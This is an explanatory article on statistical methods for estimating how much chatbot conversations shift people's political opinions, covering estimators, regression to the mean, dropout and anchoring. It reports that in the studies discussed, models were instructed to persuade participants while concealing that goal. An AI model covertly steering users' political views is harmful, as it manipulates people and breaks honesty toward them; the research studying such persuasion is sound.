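# Measuring attitude change in survey experiments on conversational AI persuasion

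## How an experiment turns a conversation into an estimate of persuasion

Survey experiments on conversational AI persuasion measure how much a chatbot can change people's opinions. The chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large amounts of text to write replies to users. In a typical experiment, paid participants talk online with a model instructed to argue for a political position. Afterwards they rate how much they agree with that position, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then report how far the conversations moved opinion as a single number, such as 9 points.

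The estimate of persuasion compares participants' answers after the conversation with the answers they would have given without it, which cannot be observed. It also assumes that the answers they gave reflect what they think.

### The missing answer

Suppose a woman talks with a chatbot that argues for lower immigration, and afterwards rates her agreement at 62. The rating alone reveals nothing about persuasion, since she might have answered 62 anyway. The effect of the conversation on her is the difference between her 62 and the rating she would have given at the same moment without the conversation. Statisticians call these two ratings her potential outcomes. With Yᵢ(1) for person i's answer after a persuasive conversation and Yᵢ(0) for the same person's answer without one, the individual effect is

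τᵢ = Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0).

Only one of the two outcomes can ever occur. The statistician Paul Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference in 1986. *Causal Inference* (2025), an overview of the field, treats it as a missing data problem, because at least one of the two values is missing for every person. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) points out that identical twins would supply the missing value, but only if nothing except the treatment could make their outcomes differ.

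The answer the woman gave before the conversation is an imperfect substitute for the one she would have given later without it, because the two come from different moments. Between two askings, people reread the statement, think about it for longer or click on a slightly different spot, and their answers move without any persuasion. The uncontrolled change is the average shift from first answer to second among people who had the conversation, with no comparison group. It mixes these movements with the effect of the conversation.

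Experimenters therefore estimate the average effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], instead of individual effects. Because an average of differences equals a difference of averages, this is the mean answer if everyone had the conversation minus the mean answer if no one did. Experimenters can estimate these two means from different groups of people, provided they assign people to the groups at random.

An invented example with four people shows why chance is enough.

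| Person | Answer without the conversation | Answer with it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 48 | 18 |
| B | 55 | 62 | 7 |
| C | 80 | 82 | 2 |
| D | 45 | 54 | 9 |
| Average | 52.5 | 61.5 | 9 |

The true average effect is 9 points. An experimenter who picks two of the four people at random for the conversation sees only two numbers from each column. Picking A and C gives a treated mean of 65, a control mean of 50 and an estimate of 15. Picking A and B gives an estimate of −7.5. The six possible draws give estimates of −7.5, 15, −16.5, 34.5, 3 and 25.5. Most are far from 9, but their average is exactly 9. *Unbiased Regression-Adjusted Estimation of Average Treatment Effects in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025) uses this framework, in which each person's potential answers are fixed and only the assignment is random.

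If people chose for themselves instead, and only B and C, who like the policy best, were willing to chat about it, the estimate would be 34.5 every time. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) shows a similar problem with simulated medical data. The treatment harms patients by about half a unit on average, but a perfect doctor gives it only to patients it will not harm, so treated patients do better than untreated ones. When treatment is assigned at random, the comparison gives a result close to the true negative value. *A Survey of Causal Inference Frameworks* (2022) notes that random assignment balances the groups on unmeasured characteristics as well as measured ones. This is why the answers of the control group, the participants randomly assigned to have no persuasive conversation on the issue, can stand in for the answers treated participants would have given without one.

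### Bias, random error and reported opinion

The example also shows two kinds of error. Random error is the scatter of single estimates around their average, such as the distance from 9 to 15 or to −7.5. Bias is the distance between that average and the truth. It is zero when the draw is random and 25.5 points when B and C select themselves.

Random error shrinks as the study grows. For a plain difference between two group means its usual measure, the standard error, is

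SE = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀),

where s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations of the answers in the treated group and the control group, and n₁ and n₀ the numbers of people. Four times as many participants halve it. Bias does not shrink at all. A biased study with 70,000 participants yields a very precise wrong answer, and its narrow confidence interval gives no warning, because the interval reflects random error only.

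Random assignment removes the bias that comes from who has the conversation. It gives no such guarantee about the questionnaire. Researchers want to know about opinions and observe only reports, meaning positions of a slider on a screen. For present purposes a person's true opinion can be the answer that he or she would give with no wish to please the researchers, to agree with an earlier answer or to get through the survey quickly. (Whether people hold such an opinion on every policy before someone asks is doubtful, but the definition will do.) Write each report as the true opinion plus a reporting error e. The comparison of the two groups then yields

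difference in reports = effect on opinion + (mean e among the treated − mean e in the control group).

An error that is the same in both groups, such as everyone overstating their agreement by 5 points, does not change the estimate. But if treated participants overstate their agreement by 2 points out of politeness to the chatbot or the researchers, and control participants do not, the estimate is 2 points too high.

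Subtracting the control group's mean does not remove errors that depend on how much a person's attitude changed. For example, people who changed their minds might report only four fifths of the change because they remember their earlier answer and do not want to look fickle. A true effect of 10 points would then appear as 8. Control participants heard no arguments, so they have little change to underreport, and subtracting their mean does not recover the missing 2 points. This shrinking toward zero is called attenuation.

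### The UK AI Security Institute's design

The largest experiments of this kind come from a team led by researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, reports three studies that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran between December 2024 and May 2025. The studies covered 19 models, 707 political issues and 76,977 UK adults recruited through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take surveys.

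Participants began with a short writing task, which screened out incoherent answers. They then read a consent form that mentioned a possible conversation with an AI model and gave demographic details. The software then drew one issue at random for each participant. Each issue was a policy statement, such as that the UK should reduce its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing become more expensive.

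The researchers measured baseline attitudes with three items, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants rated how much they opposed or supported the policy, and how much they agreed that it would be a bad idea and that it would have good consequences. The researchers reversed the "bad idea" item so that a high number always meant support. For example, answers of 60, 30 and 65 became 60, 70 and 65, for an average of 65. On the next page, participants saw their overall score again and explained in detail, in a text box, why they felt that way.

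Participants then had a conversation of 2 to 10 turns with the model. They could leave after the second turn and still be paid, but persuasive conversations averaged 7 turns and 9 minutes. The model was instructed to persuade users to support the policy statement, to make those who already agreed agree more strongly, and not to reveal this goal. It was also randomly assigned a rhetorical strategy, such as storytelling, moral arguments or heavy use of facts.

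Most control participants also talked with a model, but about harmless subjects such as dogs, cats, working from home or the iPhone. In the first study, some read a short non-political text instead. Both groups answered the items twice and wrote down their reasons, and nearly everyone spent time with a chatbot, so any effect these experiences have on both groups equally cancels out in the comparison. The estimate combines the effects of the two remaining differences, which are that the treated participants heard arguments and that they spent several minutes thinking about the issue.

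After the conversation everyone answered the same three items again. Hackenburg and colleagues define the persuasive effect as the difference between the treated and the control group in these second answers. In practice they fit a regression,

second answer = a + τ · (1 if treated, 0 if control) + b · baseline answer + error,

and report τ. The baseline answer serves here to make the estimate more precise, and τ remains a comparison between groups.

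Larger groups give more precise estimates. In the first study, OpenAI's GPT-4o had an estimated effect of 8.4 percentage points (pp), with a standard error of 0.26, based on 6,686 conversations. In the second study, GPT-4.5 had an estimated effect of 11.4 pp, with a standard error of 0.69, based on 689 conversations and a much smaller control group. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4.5 therefore runs from 10.1 to 12.8 pp, more than twice as wide as the interval for GPT-4o.

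Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but dropout afterwards can bias the comparison. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after assignment, and the rates differed between groups. In the second study, 1.5% of the control group gave no second answer, compared with 4.9% of those who talked with GPT-4.5. If the people who leave are those annoyed by a pushy chatbot, the estimate based on those who remain will be too high. To check this, the team replaced each missing answer with the person's baseline answer, as if nobody who left had changed their attitude. The GPT-4.5 estimate fell from 11.4 to about 11.0 pp, and the overall findings held. The check does not account for people who left after moving away from the chatbot's position, but at these dropout rates, even an average shift of 10 points away among those who left would lower the estimate by only about another half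 a point.

### The headline figure

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an average effect of 9.4 pp across the conditions they tested. These are points on the 0–100 agreement scale, not the percentage of people who changed sides. The average would be 9.4 if everyone moved by 9.4 points, but also if one person in five moved by 47 points and the rest did not move.

The headline figure is an average over persuasive conversations, weighted by how often the researchers assigned each kind. It combines small open models with the strongest commercial ones of early 2025, weak rhetorical strategies with good ones, and models specially trained in persuasion with models that weren't. In the second study, an ordinary version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, achieved 5.9 pp. In the third, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o with an added system for picking the most persuasive reply achieved 12.7 pp. A different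 mix of models would have produced a different headline figure. The average also includes people who already agreed with the policy and so could not move much further toward it. Among those who initially disagreed, the average was 15.2 pp.

The 9.4 pp figure probably also excludes the first of the two conversations that participants had in the first study. Those first conversations covered only ten issues, and the team excluded them when it searched for the most persuasive combination of model, strategy and training. The team does not explicitly say that the 9.4 pp figure excludes them too, but weighting the published effects by the number of conversations gives roughly 9.3 pp without them and 8.8 pp with them, which suggests that it does. If so, the figure covers about 70,000 of the roughly 91,000 conversations and 697 of the 707 issues.

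The July 2025 preprint of Hackenburg and colleagues and the version that *Science* accepted give the same main estimates, 9.4 pp on average and 15.9 pp for the most persuasive combination. One other figure changed: the effect of that combination among people who initially disagreed went from 26.5 to 26.1 pp. The accepted manuscript still describes this effect as 74.3% above the average of 15.2 pp, which fits 26.5 and not 26.1, so one of the two numbers is probably left over from an earlier draft, though this doesn't affect any substantive conclusion.

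The accepted version also adds that the 76,977 participants were 42,357 different people, many of whom took part in more than one study. Each study ended with a debriefing which explained that the researchers wanted to see whether LLMs could persuade people on political issues, so those who came back had already had a chance to read what the experiment was about.

Estimates are larger for newer models under much the same design. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared persuasive chats with a non-political control chat, using models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They found an average effect of 13.9 percentage points in their first two studies. The set-up explains some of the difference, perhaps much of it, because every AI persuader used the fact-heavy strategy that had worked best before, and competitive debaters had picked the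 ten issues they expected to argue most persuasively.

### Where measurement enters

Measurement can distort such an estimate in four ways. Answering the baseline question and then explaining the answer in writing may commit people to their first opinion, which would reduce the change in their second answer. Some people tend to agree with any statement, so the wording of the items can affect the results. The scale ends at 100, so a participant who starts at 95 can report an increase of at most 5 points, however good the arguments were. Participants who guess that the study is about persuasion may report the change they think the researchers hope to find, or refuse to report a change that took place.

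## Estimating the effect with and without a baseline answer

An experiment on AI persuasion can ask participants for their opinion only after the conversation (a post-only design), or it can ask both before and after and include a control group (a pre-post design). The opinion reported before the conversation, called the baseline answer, lets researchers estimate the same effect with much less random error. It also lets them calculate how much opinions changed among participants who had the conversation, but that change is not an estimate of persuasion unless it is compared with the control group.

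### Four estimators

In a hypothetical experiment, treated participants rate a policy at 50 on average before the conversation and 61 after it, while the control group's average rises from 51 to 52. Researchers could calculate four different numbers from these averages.

The post-only difference in means compares the second answers of the two groups, 61 − 52 = 9 points. It needs no baseline answer.

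The difference in change scores is the treated group's average change minus the control group's, where each person's change is their second answer minus their first. Treated participants' answers rose by 11 points on average and control participants' by 1, so the estimate is 10. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Design*, a guide for researchers who run experiments, calls this method difference-in-differences.

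Hackenburg and his co-authors use regression adjustment, also called analysis of covariance (ANCOVA). The treated group started 1 point lower, and this method corrects for that gap only to the extent that first answers predict second ones. If people who start 1 point higher end 0.8 points higher on average, the estimate is 9 + 0.8 = 9.8.

Uncontrolled change is the shift among treated participants alone, 61 − 50 = 11 points.

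The first three estimators share one formula. With X for first answers, Y for second answers, bars for averages, and T and C for the treated and control groups,

estimate = (Ȳ_T − Ȳ_C) − b(X̄_T − X̄_C).

The post-only estimator sets b to 0, the change-score estimator sets it to 1, and regression adjustment estimates it from the data. Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, point out that the change score is a special case of the regression and that b rarely equals 1 in practice. In a large randomized experiment, all three estimate the same treatment effect without noticeable bias, but they differ in precision.

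### How much random error the baseline removes

Suppose answers have the same standard deviation s in both groups and at both times, and the two answers of one person correlate at r. The variance of Y − bX, the quantity that the formula averages, is then

s²(1 + b² − 2br).

Setting b to 0 gives s², and setting it to 1 gives 2s²(1 − r). The smallest possible value is s²(1 − r²), at b = r, and this is the value that the regression finds. For two groups of n people each, the standard errors are

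- post-only: s√(2/n)
- change scores: s√(2/n) × √(2(1 − r))
- regression adjustment: s√(2/n) × √(1 − r²).

Suppose answers have a standard deviation of s = 25 points, the correlation between baseline and final answers is r = 0.8, and each group has 500 people. The standard error of the estimated effect is then 1.58 points when comparing only final answers, 1.00 when comparing changes from baseline, and 0.95 when using regression to adjust for the baseline answer. A true effect of 3 points would be hard to distinguish from zero using only final answers, because the 95% confidence interval extends 3.1 points on either side of the estimate. With regression adjustment, it extends 1.9 points.

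The ranking of the first two depends on the correlation:

| Correlation r | Post-only | Change scores | Regression adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.58 | 1.87 | 1.51 |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.37 |
| 0.8 | 1.58 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 1.58 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 0.94 | 1.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

Subtracting the first answer from the second removes whatever the two have in common, such as a lifelong dislike of taxes. But the first answer also contains random variation, which subtraction adds to the result. When the correlation between the two answers is below r = 0.5, subtraction adds more variation than it removes, so ignoring the baseline gives a more precise estimate than using change scores. Regression avoids this problem by subtracting only a fraction, b, of the first answer, which would be close to 0 if the first answer didn't predict the second.

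An SD of 25 is realistic for this field. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 participants, baseline attitudes on a 0–100 scale had SDs between 25.4 and 26.0. The correlation between baseline and later answers varies much more. In *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes*, Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon (2017) sent canvassers door to door to talk about abortion and surveyed people before and after. Answers to single questions correlated at about 0.5 between surveys, and an index of several questions correlated at 0.9. By the formula above, regression adjustment reduces the required sample by a quarter with a single question and by about four fifths with the index. This is a good reason to average several items, as Hackenburg and his co-authors did with three.

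Answers to even a single question can be very stable when only minutes pass between them. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in the UK whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10, before and after a spoken conversation with GPT-4o. In the control group, the two answers correlated at 0.94. With a correlation that high, change scores and regression are nearly equivalent, and the team's results changed little when they switched from one to the other.

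Other background information is a poor substitute for the baseline answer. Broockman and his co-authors cite an experiment in which commercial and administrative data on voters explained only 0.5% of the variance in presidential vote choice, so adjusting for these data would reduce the necessary sample by only 0.5%.

Repeated questions also substantially increased precision in six studies without AI, reported in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021). *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) cites the sample sizes needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 SD, which is 5 points if s is 25. A post-only design needs around 1,000 respondents, and a design with a baseline needs 200 to 600, depending on the correlation. (The simple formula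 gives just under 800 for the post-only design, so 1,000 is somewhat cautious.) All of this assumes that asking the question first doesn't change the effect, which is less certain.

Precision also depends on how researchers divide participants between the groups. *DeliberationBench* (2026), a study of how six AI models shift views on twelve topics, gave each participant a 75% chance of discussing the topic and a 25% chance of being in the control group. For the same total number of participants, that split makes the standard error about 15% larger than an equal split would.

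### When the groups start apart

Even with random assignment, the treated and control groups usually start with slightly different average attitudes. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, the control group started at 51.3 and one of the treated groups at 49.3. A 2-point gap is not unusual with about 500 people per group, but it is large enough to matter when the effect being estimated is only a few points.

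If r is 0.8, people who start 2 points higher will still be about 1.6 points higher when asked again, even without treatment. A post-only comparison of those two groups would be off by 1.6 points. Comparing change scores would be off by 0.4 points in the opposite direction, because it subtracts the full 2 points when only 1.6 remain. Regression adjustment subtracts only the 1.6 points that remain. Clifton and Clifton describe the same pair of opposite errors in an acupuncture trial and recommend regression adjustment whichever outcome researchers choose.

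Such gaps are part of the random error in the formulas above, so they don't bias the post-only estimator. But a researcher who can see the gap in the data has little reason to leave it in the estimate.

### Why uncontrolled change is not a treatment effect

In the worked example, uncontrolled change has the smallest standard error of the four, 0.71 points, because it involves one group instead of two. But it includes any change that would have happened without the conversation, and researchers can't tell how large that part is without a control group.

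An experiment by Frantzi and her co-authors shows how much this can matter. For two groups, they told GPT-4o to maintain either that feminism has gone too far or that it has not gone far enough, without telling it to persuade anyone. A third group talked with a model that had no assigned stance. Control participants did not talk with an AI and recorded a short audio message about their own views. Their attitudes still shifted 0.22 points toward "not far enough", perhaps because they had just spent time thinking about the question.

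The group that heard "too far" moved only 0.18 points in that direction, but the estimated effect compared with the control group was 0.38 points, about twice as large. The control group's small drift was toward "not far enough", so the group that heard that argument moved roughly 1.2 points, about a quarter more than the estimated effect of 0.96 points.

Chatting with the chatbot can itself also cause drift. Half of the topics in *DeliberationBench* concern how chatbots should behave toward people, and a pleasant conversation about anything might change someone's views on those topics. The study's control participants therefore talked with the chatbot about travel.

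Some studies have no such group. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, Havin and Kleinman (2025) had 200 Hebrew speakers answer five yes-or-no policy questions, then discuss them on Telegram or read short paragraphs about them, and then answer again. The discussion partner or the writer of the paragraphs was either a person or GPT-4. Between 18.4% and 23.6% of answers switched, depending on the condition. Because every confidence interval excluded zero, they conclude that participants changed their opinions significantly in all four conditions.

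That test is too easy to pass, because a share of switched answers can't be negative and any unreliability in the answers pushes it above zero. If people with perfectly fixed opinions gave the wrong answer 10% of the time at each asking, 18% of their answers would switch (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). Unreliability could also explain why people and bots, and chats and paragraphs, all produced about the same figure.

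Participants in the study switched more often when their partner had disagreed with them at the start, especially in live chats. This is better evidence of persuasion because random slips wouldn't depend on the partner's opinion. Havin and Kleinman also randomized the bot's opinions, so the comparison is close to a real experiment in the bot conditions, although the pattern was less consistent when participants only read the bot's paragraphs. Some persuasion probably took place, but the share of switched answers does not measure how much.

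A study that randomizes something other than persuasion can still give a valid estimate of the effect of what it randomizes. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) randomly assigned participants to see or not see a warning before they talked with a model that tried to change their views. The difference between the groups estimates the effect of the warning. The before-and-after shift among unwarned participants does not isolate the effect of persuasion, because there was no control group that skipped the persuasive conversation.

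A very small control group is not much better than none. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) lists 9 control rounds, compared with 106 in a cohort whose members chose their own propositions. If answers varied as they do in the worked example, the average drift across those 9 rounds would have a standard error of about 5 points, as large as many of the effects in this field.

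### Regression to the mean

Answers drift predictably when researchers select people by their first answers. Suppose a population averages 50 with an SD of 25, the correlation between first and second answers is 0.8, and a study recruits people who rated a policy at 80. If they are asked again with no persuasion in between, they will average about 74.

To see why, think of each answer as a stable opinion plus a momentary part, which covers things like mood, a misreading or a slip of the mouse. A correlation of 0.8 means that stable opinions account for 80% of the variance. People who answered 80 are 30 points above average, and in a bell-shaped distribution about 24 of those points are stable on average and 6 are momentary. The group contains more people whose momentary part happened to push them up than people whom it pushed down, because the first kind were likelier to reach 80. At the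 second asking the momentary parts average zero again, and the 6 points disappear. In general,

expected second answer = μ + r(x − μ),

where μ is the population mean and x the first answer. Here that is 50 + 0.8 × 30 = 74. People who first answered 20 rise to 26 in the same way. At r = 0.5 the group at 80 would fall all the way to 65.

This is regression to the mean, which Francis Galton described in 1886 in a study of inherited height. In a persuasion study, it's easy to mistake for persuasion. A chatbot that argues against people's views will appear to have moved those who first answered 80 down by 6 points and those who first answered 20 up by 6, even if everyone ignored it. If the chatbot instead argues for what people already believe, it will appear to have backfired.

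Randomly assigning the selected people to the persuasive conversation or a control group removes the problem. If the conversation lowers agreement by 10 points, treated participants might fall from 80 to 64 and control participants from 80 to 74. The treated group's change alone gives an estimate of 16 points, while comparing the groups gives the correct 10, with or without a baseline adjustment. The control participants must be selected in the same way, because a control group drawn from the whole population would stay at 50 and show no drift to subtract.

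Regression to the mean is not always this strong. In the control group of Frantzi and her co-authors, participants whose first answer was 1 point higher gave a second answer that was, on average, 1.02 points higher, so extreme answers did not move back toward the average. Participants gave both answers in one sitting and may have remembered their first. Regression to the mean is probably a bigger concern when the two answers are days or weeks apart.

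### Studies that choose the argument by the baseline answer

In the studies by Hackenburg and his co-authors, the direction of persuasion did not depend on the baseline answer, but some other AI studies are designed so that it does.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate on a scale from 1 to 9 how immoral they found acts such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. Each participant discussed four of the acts with a persuasive chatbot, which argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For the four control acts, the participant chatted with a neutral bot about topics such as dogs and cats. Among the 47 people who completed the follow-up, ratings the chatbot tried to lower fell from 7.48 to 6.98. Among 26 people with ratings it tried to raise,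 those ratings rose from 3.19 to 4.44. Ratings of the control acts did not change.

But the control ratings averaged about 5.4 to 5.6, near the middle of the scale, because they combined high and low ratings. Regression to the mean would lower the high ratings and raise the low ones, and these changes would cancel in the average, so the flat average cannot rule it out. If the first and second ratings correlated at 0.8, regression alone would lower the high ratings by about 0.3 to 0.4 points and raise the low ones by about 0.4 to 0.6. That would account for most of the shift toward leniency but less than half of the shift toward strictness. With only a five-minute chat between the ratings, the correlation may well have been higher, which would make these figures smaller.

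The remedy is to split the control ratings by the same rule, then compare the high groups with each other and the low groups with each other. Teng and her co-authors write that additional analyses excluded regression to the mean, but when they split the control condition by baseline in their supplement, they find regression at the follow-up two weeks later. That weakens their most striking claim, that the effect grew stronger over those two weeks, because two answers usually correlate less as time passes, which increases regression to the mean.

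In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) also had the AI argue against each participant's first answer. They measured the absolute change, which is the size of the shift regardless of direction, on a five-point scale. It averaged 0.75 in the group they call the control, 0.87 after a chat with a standard bot and 0.93 after a chat with a personalized one.

These figures alone are weak evidence about persuasion. Absolute changes don't cancel out, so unreliable answers produce a positive average even when nobody changes their mind. With s = 25 and r = 0.8, answers would move by an average of nearly 13 points on a 100-point scale without any persuasion. The measure also treats movement away from the chatbot's position the same as movement toward it. The control participants read an argument against their own view and could search the web, so the comparison concerns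 what a chat adds to reading. A rough calculation from the published SDs puts both differences, 0.12 and 0.18, below one standard error. Jiang and her co-authors conclude that opinions barely shifted.

### Effects among people who first disagreed

A baseline answer lets researchers estimate the effect separately for people who started out opposed. A post-only design can't do this, because treated people answer only after the conversation, when their answers already include the effect. Sorting by those answers would group some people who had been persuaded with the original supporters.

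Sorting participants by their baseline answers makes a control group even more important. Clifton and Clifton show that change scores correlate with baseline scores even when a treatment does nothing. If baseline and follow-up scores have equal SDs and a correlation of r, the correlation between baseline and change is −√((1 − r)/2), or −0.32 at r = 0.8. People who start low will therefore seem the most persuadable in nearly any study that looks only at change. At r = 0.8, if those who first disagreed averaged 25 in a population with a mean of 50, their average would rise by 5 points without their hearing an argument.

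Hackenburg and his co-authors report a 15.2 percentage point effect for participants who initially disagreed. This estimate should be free of this error because they compared treated people with a control group. Frantzi and her co-authors tested the pattern within their regression. For each point that a participant started closer to "too far", the effect of hearing "not far enough" grew by 0.25 points. The corresponding pattern for the chatbot that argued "too far" was weak and not statistically significant.

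Estimates for subgroups are less precise because the groups are smaller and because first answers vary less within a subgroup, which lowers the correlation between first and second answers. If first answers follow a bell-shaped distribution and the overall correlation is 0.8, the correlation among people in the lower half is about 0.63, and change scores lose most of their advantage over a post-only comparison.

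### Filling in missing answers

The baseline answer also helps when participants leave before the second question. In their check on dropout, Hackenburg and colleagues substituted it for the missing second answer of the 1.7% to 3.5% of participants who left.

If a share d of treated participants leaves before giving a final answer, filling in their baseline answers reduces an effect of τ to roughly (1 − d)τ, because they are counted as unmoved. At 3.5% dropout, an effect of 9.4 points would shrink by about 0.3 points. An alternative is to predict each missing answer from the final answers of participants in the same group who gave the same baseline answer and stayed. This barely changes the estimate, but it assumes that the leavers would have responded to the conversation like those who stayed.

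Without a baseline, researchers who want to avoid assumptions about the missing answers must consider the extreme cases, in which every missing answer is 0 in one group and 100 in the other. For GPT-4.5 in the second study, dropout was 4.9% in the treatment group and 1.5% in the control group, so the highest and lowest possible estimates would be 6.4 points apart, more than half of the estimated effect.

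Researchers can also use baseline answers to check whether dropout has made the groups different. Broockman and his co-authors recommend testing whether the people who remain in each group had similar baseline answers, which is much more sensitive than comparing their age or gender. Teng and her co-authors compared the six people who missed their follow-up with the 47 who came back and found nearly identical baseline ratings, 6.02 and 6.06, though six people are too few to rule out a real difference. Even in a large sample with matching baseline answers, the people who left might have reacted to the chatbot differently from those who stayed.

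## How a first answer can change the second

Asking for a baseline answer makes the estimate more precise, but it also means participants have stated an opinion before the persuasion starts. Psychologists have described several ways this could change the second answer, some of which would make persuasion look weaker than it is and others stronger. Nearly all the research on these effects comes from experiments without AI.

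### Changes that cancel and changes that do not

Like other reporting errors, a change caused by the baseline question biases the estimate only if it differs between the treated and control groups. For example, in a post-only design the treated group might average 62 and the control group 52, an effect of 10 points. If adding a baseline question raises everyone's later answer by 3 points, the estimate is still 10. If it lowers only the treated group's average, by 2 points, the estimate falls to 8.

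The psychologists Campbell and Stanley made this distinction in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963). They called the shared change a main effect of testing and the unequal change an interaction between testing and treatment. A control group removes only the main effect. They regarded the interaction as a problem of generalization. In the example, 8 points is the correct effect for people who have just rated the policy, but not for people who haven't. They thought this problem mattered little in schools, where tests are routine, and more in research on mass communication, where attitude questionnaires are unusual. Chatbot conversations resemble the second case, since few people fill in a rating scale before asking a chatbot about immigration.

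### Consistency pressure

Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance (1957) holds that people find conflicting thoughts unpleasant and try to reduce the conflict. A participant who rated a policy at 40 and now leans toward 60 can reduce this conflict in two ways, both of which attenuate the measured change. She can report 45, which hides part of a real change. Or she can look for faults in the chatbot's arguments, so that her opinion changes less than it would have without the baseline question.

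People differ in how much they care about being consistent. In 1995, Cialdini, Trost and Newsom developed a questionnaire to measure this, and found that only people with high scores behaved as consistency theories predict.

For consistency pressure to affect the second report, people must also remember roughly what they first answered and notice that their new answer differs, but many do not. Jordan and colleagues asked participants in three of their experiments whether their views had changed since the earlier question. About 30% had given a different second answer. Of these, only 39% correctly reported the change, while 50% said that their views had stayed about the same and 11% reported a change in the wrong direction.

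If consistency pressure causes attenuation, the attenuation should be strongest among people who know whether they have changed. Jordan and colleagues found that the treatment effect was 54% smaller than in the post-only design among participants who described their own change correctly, and 2% smaller among the others. But they warn that this is only suggestive, because they sorted people by something measured after the treatment. This is a serious problem because, according to the published counts, about five in six of the "correct" participants had given the same answer twice and said so. A group made up mostly of people whose answers did not change will show a small effect, whatever the reason their answers stayed the same.

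If attenuation occurs because people remember their first answer, it should also fade as more questions separate the two answers, and the estimated effect should grow. Jordan and colleagues varied this distance from zero to about 20 survey items and found that each additional item instead reduced the estimated effect by about 1.4% of its average size. This small trend is hard to interpret because the longer gaps also contained other repeated questions, which may have affected how people answered. Still, there is no sign that a few minutes of other questions remove the bias.

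### Anchoring

Anchoring can produce the same attenuation in people who have no wish to be consistent. In a classic experiment published in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among participants who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, although the number was plainly irrelevant.

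One explanation for anchoring is that people start from the anchor and adjust too little. In *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Mandel and Rinott (2025) favor another explanation, that considering whether a number could be right brings supporting facts to mind, which then influence the estimate. On this account, people can forget their first answer and still be influenced by it, because the thoughts that supported it remain easy to recall. If so, Hackenburg and his co-authors may have strengthened the anchor by asking participants to explain their first answer in writing.

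A simple formula shows the consequence. Suppose the second answer is a weighted average,

second answer = (1 − w) × (answer without anchoring) + w × (first answer).

If each person's second answer is a weighted average of their first answer, with weight w, and their current attitude, with weight 1 − w, the experiment will underestimate the true effect, τ. Random assignment makes first answers equal on average in the two groups, so they cancel when we subtract one group's average second answer from the other's. The estimated effect is therefore (1 − w)τ instead of τ.

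Experiments by Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues give a rough estimate of w. They asked Israeli adults whether the chance of a recession was above or below a given percentage, then asked them to estimate it on a slider from 0 to 100. Raising the anchor from 5% to 40% raised the average estimate by 3.5 points, or 0.10 points per point of anchor. Raising it from 10% to 80% in a new sample raised the average estimate by 16.1 points, or 0.23 per point. If w is 0.10 or 0.23, a true effect of 10 points would appear as 9.0 or 7.7 points. When they asked the second sample again about nine days later, without an anchor, 4.7 of the 16.1 points remained, so a delay between the two answers may weaken anchoring without removing it.

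These weights may not apply to opinions about policy, because the researchers supplied the anchors and few participants knew the quantity they were estimating. A person's own earlier answer could have more influence, since anchors close to what people already believe tend to affect them more than implausible ones. It could also have less, since people usually know more about their own views than about the chance of a recession.

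### Priming and opinions formed on the spot

A question can also change what people think about. In a 1992 article, John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued that most people hold a mixture of considerations for and against each issue, rather than a finished opinion, and answer from whichever come to mind. Priming occurs when an earlier question makes some of these considerations easier to recall. In 1988, Roger Tourangeau and Kenneth Rasinski described how earlier questions can affect each stage of answering, from understanding the question to choosing a response.

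Priming can bias results in either direction. Campbell and Stanley imagined an audience that watches *Gentleman's Agreement*, a film against antisemitism, right after a 100-item test of antisemitic attitudes. Without the test, some viewers might enjoy the love story and miss the social problem. The test would draw their attention to the problem and might make the film more persuasive. But a baseline question can also remind people of their objections and make them harder to persuade.

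The wording of the first question can affect the second answer. *Pretesting as determinant of attitude change in evaluation research* (1979) reports an experiment with 119 undergraduates on attitudes toward a programmed textbook, which teaches in small steps with frequent questions. A first questionnaire made up mostly of negative statements about this way of teaching distorted the attitudes students reported afterwards. In a persuasion experiment, a similar distortion would bias the estimated effect only if it differed between the two groups. For example, the estimate would be too high if the AI answered the objections the questionnaire had raised while control participants went on thinking about them.

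Asking people about a topic beforehand probably sensitizes them less to a conversation than to a film whose message they might miss. A chatbot that argues for lower immigration makes the subject obvious within a turn or two, even to people who weren't asked about it first.

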